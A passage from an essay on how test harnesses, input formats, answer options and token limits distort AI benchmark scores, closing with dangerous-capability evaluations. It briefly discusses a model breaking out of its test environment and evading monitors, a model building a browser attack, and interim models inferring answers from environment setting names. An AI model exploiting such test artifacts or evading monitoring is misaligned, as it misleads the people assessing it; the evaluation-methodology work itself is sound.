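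OpenAI's result also weakens the earlier diagnosis of reasoning errors. A model may retry an idea that it rejected ten moves ago because it no longer has the reasoning that led it to reject the idea. In a replay, this can look the same as bad reasoning.

Reports soon compared the new score with one from a different set of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games with memory features, and Opus 5's came from the semi-private games without them, so the comparison can't show which model is better. With ARC Prize's harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

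### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

In September, ARC Prize ran its own comparison of the harnesses on the semi-private games, using OpenAI's new model, and reported it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The *standard harness* gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model selects. The *provider adapter* uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra meant preserving its reasoning between steps and using compaction. Users can also set the model's reasoning effort.

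| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Channel gap (points) | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |

With the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score by 24 points. With the adapter, it made almost no difference. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. A likely explanation is that reasoning more at every step can make up for losing earlier reasoning, so a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has less need to do so. There was also little room for improvement above 98%.

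The costs fit this explanation. With the standard harness, medium effort was the most expensive setting because the model took more steps, even though it reasoned less at each one. ARC Prize also compared 167 pairs of runs in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's announcement and much of the press coverage used the 99.9% score, the highest of several results. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% could easily be chance. Constantin also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Astra was tested with the adapter and Sol with the standard harness.

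With the standard harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. The adapter adds another 36 points at maximum effort. Constantin's title therefore overstates the harness's contribution. The same two memory features had raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, though on the public games. These features carry forward what the model has already seen and worked out, so they would be of little help to a model that couldn't work out the rules.

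### Later results

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness, is in the same column as a GPT-6 score of 99.95%, which must come from the adapter. A reader would think that OpenAI's models had gone from failing to near-perfect scores in two months, and couldn't tell from the list that the test had also changed.

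*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the missing scores from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, so its 97.7% in the list presumably came from an adapter.

The choice of harness therefore changes the ranking. Fable leads Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapters. Fable may be better at writing useful notes to itself, or Anthropic's memory features may add less than OpenAI's. The adapter scores are also so close to 100% that only the standard scores still distinguish the best models.

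Faisal describes a prize-winning alternative to compaction by Alexis Fox and co-authors, which stores everything the model saw and did and lets it search the record with code. This avoids deciding in advance what will matter later, but the model must realise that it should look something up.

### One plain set-up or each company's own

ARC Prize originally planned to publish official scores only from one plain set-up, in which every model got the same prompt and no extra tools. It wanted to know how a model copes with a problem that nobody has prepared it for, and people had completed the games without training, instructions or tools. If engineers who know the games build a harness for them, they can put their own strategies into it, and the score then partly reflects the engineers' intelligence. Using the same set-up for every model also makes it easier to compare companies.

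ARC Prize described this as testing without a harness, but a program that discards reasoning and drops old messages is also a harness. Treating every model the same way can also suit some models much better than others, just as giving elephants and chimpanzees the same stick suits the chimpanzees better.

OpenAI objected that the plain set-up didn't match how people use its models. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, both use retained reasoning and compaction, so a test without these features underestimates what users get. OpenAI therefore recommends that testers use the same settings as its products.

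Another argument for the adapter comes from ARC Prize's own policy, which aims to give people and AI systems the same testing procedure. A person who works out a rule on one move remembers it on the next without writing it down, while a model on the standard harness has to put it in a note. The adapter is closer to the conditions people are tested under in this respect.

The best reply is that the standard harness does provide a memory. ARC Prize told the model in its original prompt that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could record its discoveries there. A model that replied only "key 3" failed to use that memory. Whether taking good notes is part of the ability being tested depends on the claim, as it did with GPT-4 and its code tool. It is part of that ability for someone who plans to run a model through an equally plain interface.

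According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, rejected tools built for the test but accepted settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that are available to everyone who uses its models through the programming interface. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

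This distinction is sensible because a general memory feature contains no information about how to win a particular game. But it may be hard to apply, because a company could offer a feature to every customer and still tune its details to raise its ARC-AGI-3 score. And when outsiders can't read a model's reasoning state, as with OpenAI's, the tester can't inspect what the model carried from one step to the next.

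ARC Prize's current policy allows it to report both conditions, separately labelled, on the grounds that they measure different things. It still adds tools such as code execution or web search only if it declares them. Reporting both conditions is better than choosing one, but readers only benefit if the labels stay with the scores, and the results list omits them. The policy also caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, which all eight Astra runs in the table above exceeded.

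### A harness built for the games

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the whole public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a custom harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize concluded that neither the model's perception of the frames nor the format of the interface was holding models back, because the model could succeed through that interface with the right strategy. Success with the Duke harness doesn't establish this, because the harness may have changed more than the strategy. If it supplied only a strategy, and left the frames and the handling of memory as they were, then the format can't have made success impossible in that game. If it also described the frames in words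 or kept more of the history, the original channel may have been the obstacle.

The researchers could find out which explanation is right by running the model on the same game with one part of the harness at a time: the strategy, the extra memory or the redescribed frames. The score of zero on BP35 doesn't help decide between the explanations, because the harness may have lacked the right strategy or failed to fix a different problem with the channel. OpenAI's later experiment showed that memory handling, at least, had held back one model.

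ARC Prize also concluded that success with a custom harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The published example, TR87, is puzzling because ARC Prize says the researchers worked on three other games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. The 97.1% might therefore come from a harness working on a game it wasn't built for.

Later results also count against a strong version of this conclusion. ARC Prize runs its competition on the fully private games, and entrants' systems have no internet access. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%. An earlier entry from the same team had won the first interim prize with 1.21%, according to Banwait's study, discussed below. The later system may have used better models or more training as well as a better harness. But a system built for ARC-AGI-3 can evidently do well on ARC-AGI-3 games that its makers have never seen.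 ARC Prize is right that its performance on anything else can't be inferred from the score.

High scores on the public games are the least trustworthy. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

More elaborate tools can also make a system worse. Tufa Labs' early entry let a small open model write code to play the games, and the team reported that hand-made tools hurt its performance, according to ARC Prize. The system kept playing by dropping its oldest messages, the method OpenAI complained about. It won with a score of only 1.21%, so its win doesn't show that dropping messages is harmless.

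### Number grids and pictures

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a picture, but in the official tests OpenAI described, the model received each frame as text. To tell whether a wall blocked the way, it had to infer from a long list of values which cells were above and below each other.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that this is the main reason models fail. He presented the opening level of LS20 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in four ways. A person needs about 10 actions to complete the level.

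| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| Grid of numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| Picture | 12–24 |
| Picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, and the ability to run code | 6 |

The difference between numbers and a picture is very large, but Banwait ran only one trial, with one model, on one easy level. It is also unclear why one trial would give a range of 12 to 24 actions. The model probably didn't succeed with the picture by luck alone, since ARC Prize calculated that random play wins this level only once in 355 attempts. But nobody knows how much the result would vary from run to run, or whether it would hold in other games.

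Only the first two rows are close to matched versions, because the description and the code tool give the model extra help. In another trial, on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots and then finished in 6 actions when Banwait told it what the objects were and how the game worked. He takes this as evidence that the model could plan all along. That is reasonable, but discovering how the game works is much of what ARC-AGI-3 tests, so his explanation removed part of the test as well as the obstacle.

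Banwait found a smaller effect in his larger experiment, which ran an agent he built around an open Qwen model on the 25 public games. The agent scored 63.5% when it received an automatic written briefing about the frame and 59.4% when it did not. The experiment tested the briefing, not the picture, but a gain of about 4 points is hard to reconcile with his claim that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on these games.

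Other evidence suggests that number grids aren't always worse than images. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score while still sending it text, and o3 did far better on ConceptARC with digits than with images. So ARC Prize's conclusion that the format isn't an obstacle and Banwait's that it is the main one are both premature. A much better test would run several models on a dozen games, ten times each, changing only the form of the frame.

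### Screens and commands

The same question arises when agents use ordinary software. An agent can work through the screen, with clicks and keystrokes, or through typed commands or an *application programming interface* (API), which lets programs exchange data directly. To cancel six unpaid orders in an online shop, an agent using the screen has to open the right page, set a filter, scroll, and click several times for each order. An agent with an API can request a list of unpaid orders and then send one cancellation for each.

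As in the Tower of Hanoi, fewer steps mean fewer chances to make a mistake. If the first agent needs 40 steps and each step succeeds 98% of the time, it completes the whole task 45% of the time. With the same success rate per step, the second agent completes the task 87% of the time if it needs 7 steps.

In *Beyond Browsing*, Yueqi Song and colleagues (2025) compared agents that used a browser, APIs or both on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. Agents with only APIs completed more tasks than agents with only a browser. Agents with both did best, completing 38.9% of tasks, over 24 percentage points more than with the browser alone. The browser-only score therefore greatly understated how often a model could complete these tasks, and a test with only APIs would have understated it too.

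*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) made a similar comparison for desktop software by adding ready-made tools that agents could call instead of clicking. OpenAI's o3 went from 8.3% to 20.4% with 15 steps per task, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet went from 40.1% to 43.3% with 50. The tighter limit may explain o3's larger gain, because a tool that replaces ten clicks matters most when the agent is about to run out of steps. These figures therefore don't show that o3 had more trouble with screens. The agents also often ignored the tools, and even the strongest models used them at a rate of only 36.3%, so the scores don't show what the models could have done if they had used the tools whenever they were useful.

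The commands available to a system also matter. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra controlled physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands without waiting for a new model response each time. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13.

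With only ten attempts in each condition, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the controls had no effect. Robocurve allowed the same number of model calls in both conditions, which is fair if users pay per call. But the original controls used a call for every small movement, so some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with more calls. Repeating the test of the original controls with a larger allowance would show whether they prevented success or only slowed it.

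A tester comparing an agent that uses a screen with one that uses commands should start every run from the same state and check the same final result, such as which orders are still in the shop's database. Both agents need the same permissions and information. A screen may show ten orders at a time while an API returns all of them, and a command named "cancel_unpaid_orders" reveals a method that the agent using the screen has to find for itself. The tester should also record how many runs reach the limit on steps, calls or time.

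If the agent will have to operate old software with no API, the screen score is the right one. Otherwise, the tester should include a version of the test that uses commands and one that uses both commands and the screen.

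## Checking that the new channel does not supply the answer

A higher score through a new channel is evidence of hidden ability only if the system itself produced the answers. The best-known case where this condition was not met is facilitated communication, a method that became popular in the United States in the early 1990s. A helper steadied the hand or arm of a person who could not speak while that person typed. People who had never shown that they could read seemed to write fluent sentences. Supporters concluded that these people had always had the language and lacked only a suitable way to express it.

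### Who was typing?

Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested this with 12 autistic people and 9 of their helpers at an institution in New York State. The 12 were the most competent typists in its autism programme. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, on a website critical of the method, adds that, with help, nine of them regularly typed whole sentences or held long conversations. The researchers expected the test to show that the typing was genuine.

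The typists had to name pictures of familiar objects under three conditions. In one, the helper supported the typist's hand but couldn't see the picture. In another, the typist got no physical help. In the third, the typist and helper each saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones.

When the typist and the helper saw different pictures, the only correct names were for the helper's picture. If the typist saw a cup and the helper saw a shoe, the pair might type "shoe" but never "cup". In 180 trials, the judges found no clearly correct name for the typist's picture. That total presumably excludes the trials in which both people saw the same picture. The typists also could not name the pictures without help.

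Showing the typist and the helper different pictures is a much stronger test than blindfolding the helper. A typist who fails when the helper sees nothing might be nervous or have trouble finding words, but neither problem can explain why a typist names a picture that only the helper has seen.

Later studies found the same thing. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tested 11 Finnish children who had used the method for one to three years and could not validate it for any of them. *Controlled Studies*, a list kept by critics, includes dozens of experiments, and nearly all had no successes. The critics call the evidence questionable in the few exceptions, such as one study in which 2 of 7 people succeeded and another in which 3 of 18 did.

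The helpers were mostly sincere. In an experiment by Wegner and colleagues, students tried to answer questions by sensing another person's muscle movements. That person was working with the researchers and had not heard the questions. The students still got easy questions right much more often than hard ones, and they believed the other person had influenced their answers considerably. The consequences could be serious. In one case on the list, a father had to leave home for six months because of typed accusations of abuse. Tests then showed that his son's correct answers depended on what the helper knew.

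These experiments show that the typed words came from the helpers, but the typists may still have known words they couldn't type. One person on the list failed every trial with facilitated typing but communicated with 100% accuracy by handing over picture cards. More recently, The Transmitter's *Some minimally verbal autistic people show signs of written language familiarity* described a study in which participants tapped letters as they lit up. About half were faster when the letters spelled a sentence they had just heard. This suggests some knowledge of spelling, although an intense interest in letters could also explain it, and it isn't evidence that the participants can write essays.

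Newer versions of the method, in which the helper holds a letter board, are still disputed. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports on a review that found 5,856 publications mentioning them, none of which adequately tested who was writing. Supporters reply that such tests make spellers anxious, and cite *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, which found that participants looked at letters before pointing to them in a way that suggested they were choosing the letters themselves. This is some evidence that they controlled their own pointing, but asking them to spell what is shown in a picture the helper has not seen would test more directly whether the message is theirs.

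### Answering from the options alone

In AI tests, the format of the question can supply the answer, as a helper can. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then scored it on items left out of the training.

| Test | Random guessing (%) | Options alone (%) |
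|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| MMMU-Pro (image questions) | 10 | 51 |

Wrong options often differ from right ones in ways unrelated to the question. MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and a language model wrote many of the extra ones. The extra options were meant to make guessing harder, but the trained model's lead over random guessing grew from 14 points on MMLU to 31 on MMLU-Pro.

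These figures show what a model could learn to exploit, but a model under test may exploit less. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the answer options. To interpret a model's score, a tester therefore also needs that model's score from the options alone.

Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions and 45% when it sees only the options. The reference point is then 45% and not the 25% of random guessing, so being able to read the question added 25 points. To estimate the share *k* of questions to which the model knows the answer, assume that it gets all of those right and 45% of the rest:

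0.70 = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.45, so *k* = 0.25 / 0.55 ≈ 45%

The same calculation with 25% gives 60%. The lower estimate assumes that the model still uses clues in the options when it can read the question, and that the clues are just as common in questions it can't answer. If the model ignores the clues when it can read the question, 60% is the more accurate estimate.

If the same model scores 42% when it has to write its own answers, the estimates above suggest that the written format understates its ability by 3 to 18 points, rather than by the full 28-point difference between the two scores.

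The options-only score doesn't detect every kind of help from the options. For example, a model can solve an equation by trying each option in turn, but only if it sees the question. Asking for written answers, which another model can compare with the correct ones, prevents this. When Chandak and colleagues did this on GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20%, though part of that drop may reflect the extra difficulty of producing an answer instead of recognising it. Written answers also need more precise questions, since the options often show what kind of answer the examiner wants. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions for this reason.

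### Answering without the image

Similarly, models can answer many image questions without the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 image tests. The models got 66.7% right on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of expert-level questions. Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of all the questions because the models answered them correctly without the image more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions.

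A model can answer without the image because it already knows the fact or because the test has predictable answers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguished these causes by training a text-only model on four fifths of a test's questions and scoring it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. Training hardly helped on MMMU, but GPT-4o still got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the images, so it was probably relying on what it already knew. Training raised the text-only score from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos. The model could learn, for example, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is two.

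Removing the image without also training the model would not have revealed this. Before training, the text-only model scored about 25% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and on MMStar, a test whose designers had selected questions that require the image. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

Predictable answers can also make training seem to reveal or improve an ability to see. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement didn't require the videos.

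The result of the check can also depend on whether the model is told that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six tests without telling the models. Four leading models of the time kept 70–80% of their scores on average, often describing images that weren't there. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when it wasn't told, on all three tests they tried. A tester who announces that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how well a model can do from the text alone. But a model that notices the missing image may decline to answer, which also lowers the score, so the tester should count refusals separately.

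Models that keep 70–80% of their score without the images may still have used most of the images when they had them. A doctor who could guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms might still look at the X-ray. If a model can answer a question with or without the image, a correct answer when it has the image doesn't show whether it used it.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on over half a million questions from a test about chest X-rays. It beat the leading image models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on new questions from the same test. The radiologists had not studied the training questions, so this result is very little evidence about who is better at reading X-rays. But it shows that a high score on this test isn't evidence that a model can read X-rays at all.

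Test designers can't assume that checking for this once solves the problem. MMMU-Pro removed questions that text-only models could answer, but GPT-5.1 still got 829 of the remaining 1,730 (48%) right without the images.

Some tests do require the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 questions about things that people infer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit into a gap, and requires written answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, while people scored 93.1%. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored 34 to 61 points lower on the basic questions without the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test, adds a check in which the model gets the image and any answer options but not the question.

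### Descriptions that contain the reasoning

If a model reads pictures badly, a tester can give it written descriptions instead. But the person or program that writes a description may solve part of the test for the model. Suppose three panels of a puzzle contain two, four and six dots, and the model has to predict the fourth panel. The description "The panels contain 2, 4 and 6 dots" does only the counting for the model. The description "Each panel has two more dots than the last" also supplies the rule, and the test is supposed to measure whether the model can find the rule itself.

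This problem also arises in training. *Seeing with You* (2026) trains a model to describe an image so that a solver can answer a question about it, and rewards descriptions that lead to correct answers. The easiest way to earn the reward is to put the answer in the description, so another model checks for leaked answers, and descriptions that contain one get no reward.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) prevents one kind of leak by having each image described separately, so that no description can mention a pattern across several images. *VRIQ* (2026) instead tells the model to describe the whole puzzle without working out the rule. Separate descriptions are safer, because a model may work out the rule despite being told not to. But they can leave out comparisons a viewer would notice, such as one triangle being slightly larger than the next.

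A description can also make a task harder. *Puzzled by Puzzles* (Lee, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models on picture puzzles that stand for words or phrases, such as the word "water" curving downwards for "waterfall". When detailed captions replaced the pictures, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 48.2% to 41.1%, and GPT-4o's fell from 18.8% to 16.0%. A caption for the waterfall puzzle has to mention more than the word "water", or the puzzle becomes impossible, but saying that the word falls like a waterfall gives the answer away.

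### Tools that compute the answer

Some tools can also supply the answer. When GPT-4 wrote code for the letter-string puzzles, it still had to decide what to compute. But if a model takes a chess test with access to a strong chess program, it may only have to copy the program's move.

A much weaker model can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a strong model scores 35% on a set of problems alone and 90% with a tool. If a weak model goes from 5% to 88% with the same tool, the tool probably does nearly all of the problem-solving. If the weak model reaches only 12%, the strong model is probably contributing something important, such as choosing the right input for the tool. The tester should read the weak model's failures before drawing that conclusion, because they may have come from calling the tool in the wrong format.

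Some tools pose no risk of supplying the answer. Guo and colleagues let models manipulate the test images, but the models still had to make the inference themselves, and scores rose only modestly.

### A procedure for checking

Before attributing a higher score to hidden ability, a tester can do the following:

1. List every step between the original question and the marked answer, and write down whether the model, a tool, another model or a person performs it. If the model doesn't perform a step that belongs to the claimed ability, the score can't support the claim.
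2. Hide the answer from whoever prepares the input, and the question too if possible. Someone who describes a picture without knowing the question can't tailor the description to it. If the model gets both a picture and a description, deliberately mismatch a few of them, as Wheeler and colleagues did with their pictures, and see which one the answer fits.
3. Remove the question, the image or both, and run the test again. Use the score that remains as the reference point in place of random guessing. Do this with the model under test, because a weaker one may miss the clues.
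4. Put a much weaker model in the same setup. If it does almost as well, the setup is probably supplying the answers.
5. Test on fresh items that nobody saw while building the setup. A harness may suit only certain problems, like the custom one that worked on one ARC-AGI-3 game and failed on another. Write some of the items without the old templates, since new questions from the same template may have the same predictable answers.

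A setup can pass all five checks and still credit a right answer that the model reached by an unintended rule, as o3 did on the grid puzzles. To find those cases, the tester has to grade the reasoning as well.

### When no channel is neutral

Sometimes every available channel either hinders the system or helps it too much. The tester can then report a low and a high estimate and say what each includes.

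*Mirage* reports that GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images. This is a high estimate of how well it understands the images, because it includes answers from the text and from memory. Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either of two Google models had answered correctly without the images. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining 240.

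The second figure is too low. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on about 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³), so this method would remove about half of a test even if the text gave no clues to the answers. It also removes questions that GPT-5.1 could have answered from the image. And it keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so if the text leads the model to the same answer again, that answer will be wrong. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the three models with each other.

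The 61.5% is better compared with GPT-5.1's own score without the images, which was 43.8%. The images therefore added about 18 points. That difference does not count questions the model could have answered from either the image or the text alone.

On the dot puzzles, a tester might report that a model scored 30% from the pictures and 65% from descriptions of whole puzzles. The 30% is a low estimate of the model's ability to find rules because it includes mistakes in reading the pictures. The 65% may be too high if the person who wrote the descriptions did some of the reasoning, or too low if the descriptions left out something important. Describing each panel separately would narrow the range, because those descriptions can't state a rule that links the panels. If the model scored 60% from them, the tester could raise the low estimate from 30% to 60%.

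## Reporting the score and using it in safety decisions

When a tester has a low and a high estimate of the same ability, which one matters more depends on the decision. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on a test of a dangerous skill. If a model could solve 60% of the tasks but loses 20 points because of an awkward answer format, it scores 40% and the developer releases it without the safeguards. Now suppose a hospital wants a model that sorts at least 95% of referral letters correctly. If the test's answer options reveal some of the answers, a model that sorts only 85% correctly may pass and then send some patients to the wrong queue.

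| Aim of the test | Cost if the score is too low | Cost if the score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system is too weak to be dangerous | Release without adequate safeguards | Needless limits on a safe system |
| Show that a system is fit for a job | Rejection of a useful system | Reliance on an unfit system |

To support a safety decision, a developer may need to show that a model is too weak to break out of its test environment and that the program monitoring it is good enough to catch an attempt. The developer could overestimate safety if an unsuitable channel makes the model look weaker than it is, or if the channel used to test the monitor makes it look better than it is.

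### What successes and failures show

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, but the tester still has to check what the task was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, describes a test in which Astra attacked a web browser. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the released browser's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. That result would still hold if Astra scored low on another hacking test.

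A failure is harder to interpret. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview a simulated attack on industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems and couldn't finish. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version later completed the simulation. That doesn't prove the earlier version could have done it, but the earlier failure would have been a poor reason to rule the ability out.

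A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the channel was more likely to reveal that ability. Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 50% chance of having some ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the test 70% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 0.15 / 0.65, or 23%. Failure through a second, equally good channel lowers it to 8%, but only if the two channels have unrelated weaknesses. If both use pictures and the model reads pictures badly, the second failure may add almost no evidence.

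### How evaluators look for hidden ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, published guidelines on elicitation in 2024. As PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks* summarises them, testers start with basic elicitation, look at how the model fails, and work on those failures to estimate what abilities are within reach. METR also warns that testers can overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious. For example, a tester might excuse a failed run because the model mistyped a command, although typing commands correctly is part of the job.

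AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's own researchers. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. They report changes that made no difference as well as those that worked. AISI also uses elicitation to model different attackers, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in skill and computing power.

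Developers' system cards now discuss elicitation too. OpenAI tested Astra with various prompts and harnesses, and plots some of the hacking results as success against tokens used. It calls its scores a lower bound because more prompting, further training, longer runs or a different harness might reveal more capability.

Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous knowledge. On a 60-question biology test with an expert baseline of 80%, Astra scored 63.3%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, to get a deliberately high estimate, the score rose to 90%. The percentages imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasions, so Astra got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or 86%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, similarly leaves refused questions out of its scores. Both adjusted scores are above the expert baseline, so a tester who took the 63.3%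 at face value would have wrongly placed Astra below it.

A developer can also test a *helpful-only* version of a model, which it has trained to answer requests that the released model refuses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run an online influence campaign on its own. The released model refused, and the testers could have learned nothing about its ability from its refusals alone. The nonprofit SecureBio made a similar comparison in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testing the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on or off.

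Using helpful-only versions of Astra made little difference to its scores on OpenAI's most demanding biology tests. On one, which involved predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need its strictest biological safeguards. But if the scores are only a lower bound, falling short of the threshold isn't enough to establish this. The developer should also give evidence that no likely user could raise the score from 0.40 to 0.60.

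*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, found a similar gap in one developer's safety policy. The policy got half marks on this point because it listed prompting, further training and tools but did not show that these matched what an attacker might try.

Ordinary channel problems still affect these tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with Mythos 5.2. The teams reported significant problems that came from the product's interface and tools, not necessarily from the model. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that the method would detect a sudden advance soon enough.

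One of the tests OpenAI is retiring may have understated ability in some cases and overstated it in others. Astra had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but the instructions didn't say so. Astra scored 0.0%, although choosing one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. It may therefore have been answering in a way that could not earn the point, such as naming several candidates. Some interim versions of the model worked out from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true", that there was only one right answer.

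### When more effort raised the score

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much token limits lower scores. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks and ran every task ten times. They set token limits well above the usual ones, used compaction to keep long runs going, and let the models submit up to 999 answers per run.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
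|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual limit on the programming benchmark was already generous. HealthBench shows that a small limit can be enough.

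Some of these gains depend on generous scoring. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, and in half of the runs the models were told after each submission whether it was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without this feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, trying again added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone who asks a model a factual question can't tell it whether its answer is right, so the larger gain would mislead them. An attacker often can, because they can run an attack program and see whether it works.

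Token limits have an even larger effect on AISI's hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The exact hours are uncertain because they come from a fitted curve. But no model completed AISI's simulated attack, which would take an expert around 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

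Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens. Hu and Frank found the opposite with awkward answer formats, which lowered weaker models' scores more. A weak model that has no new approaches to try can't do much with a larger allowance, which would explain the difference. A fixed limit can therefore hide progress. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on two hacking benchmarks with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour limit.

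### When more effort changed little

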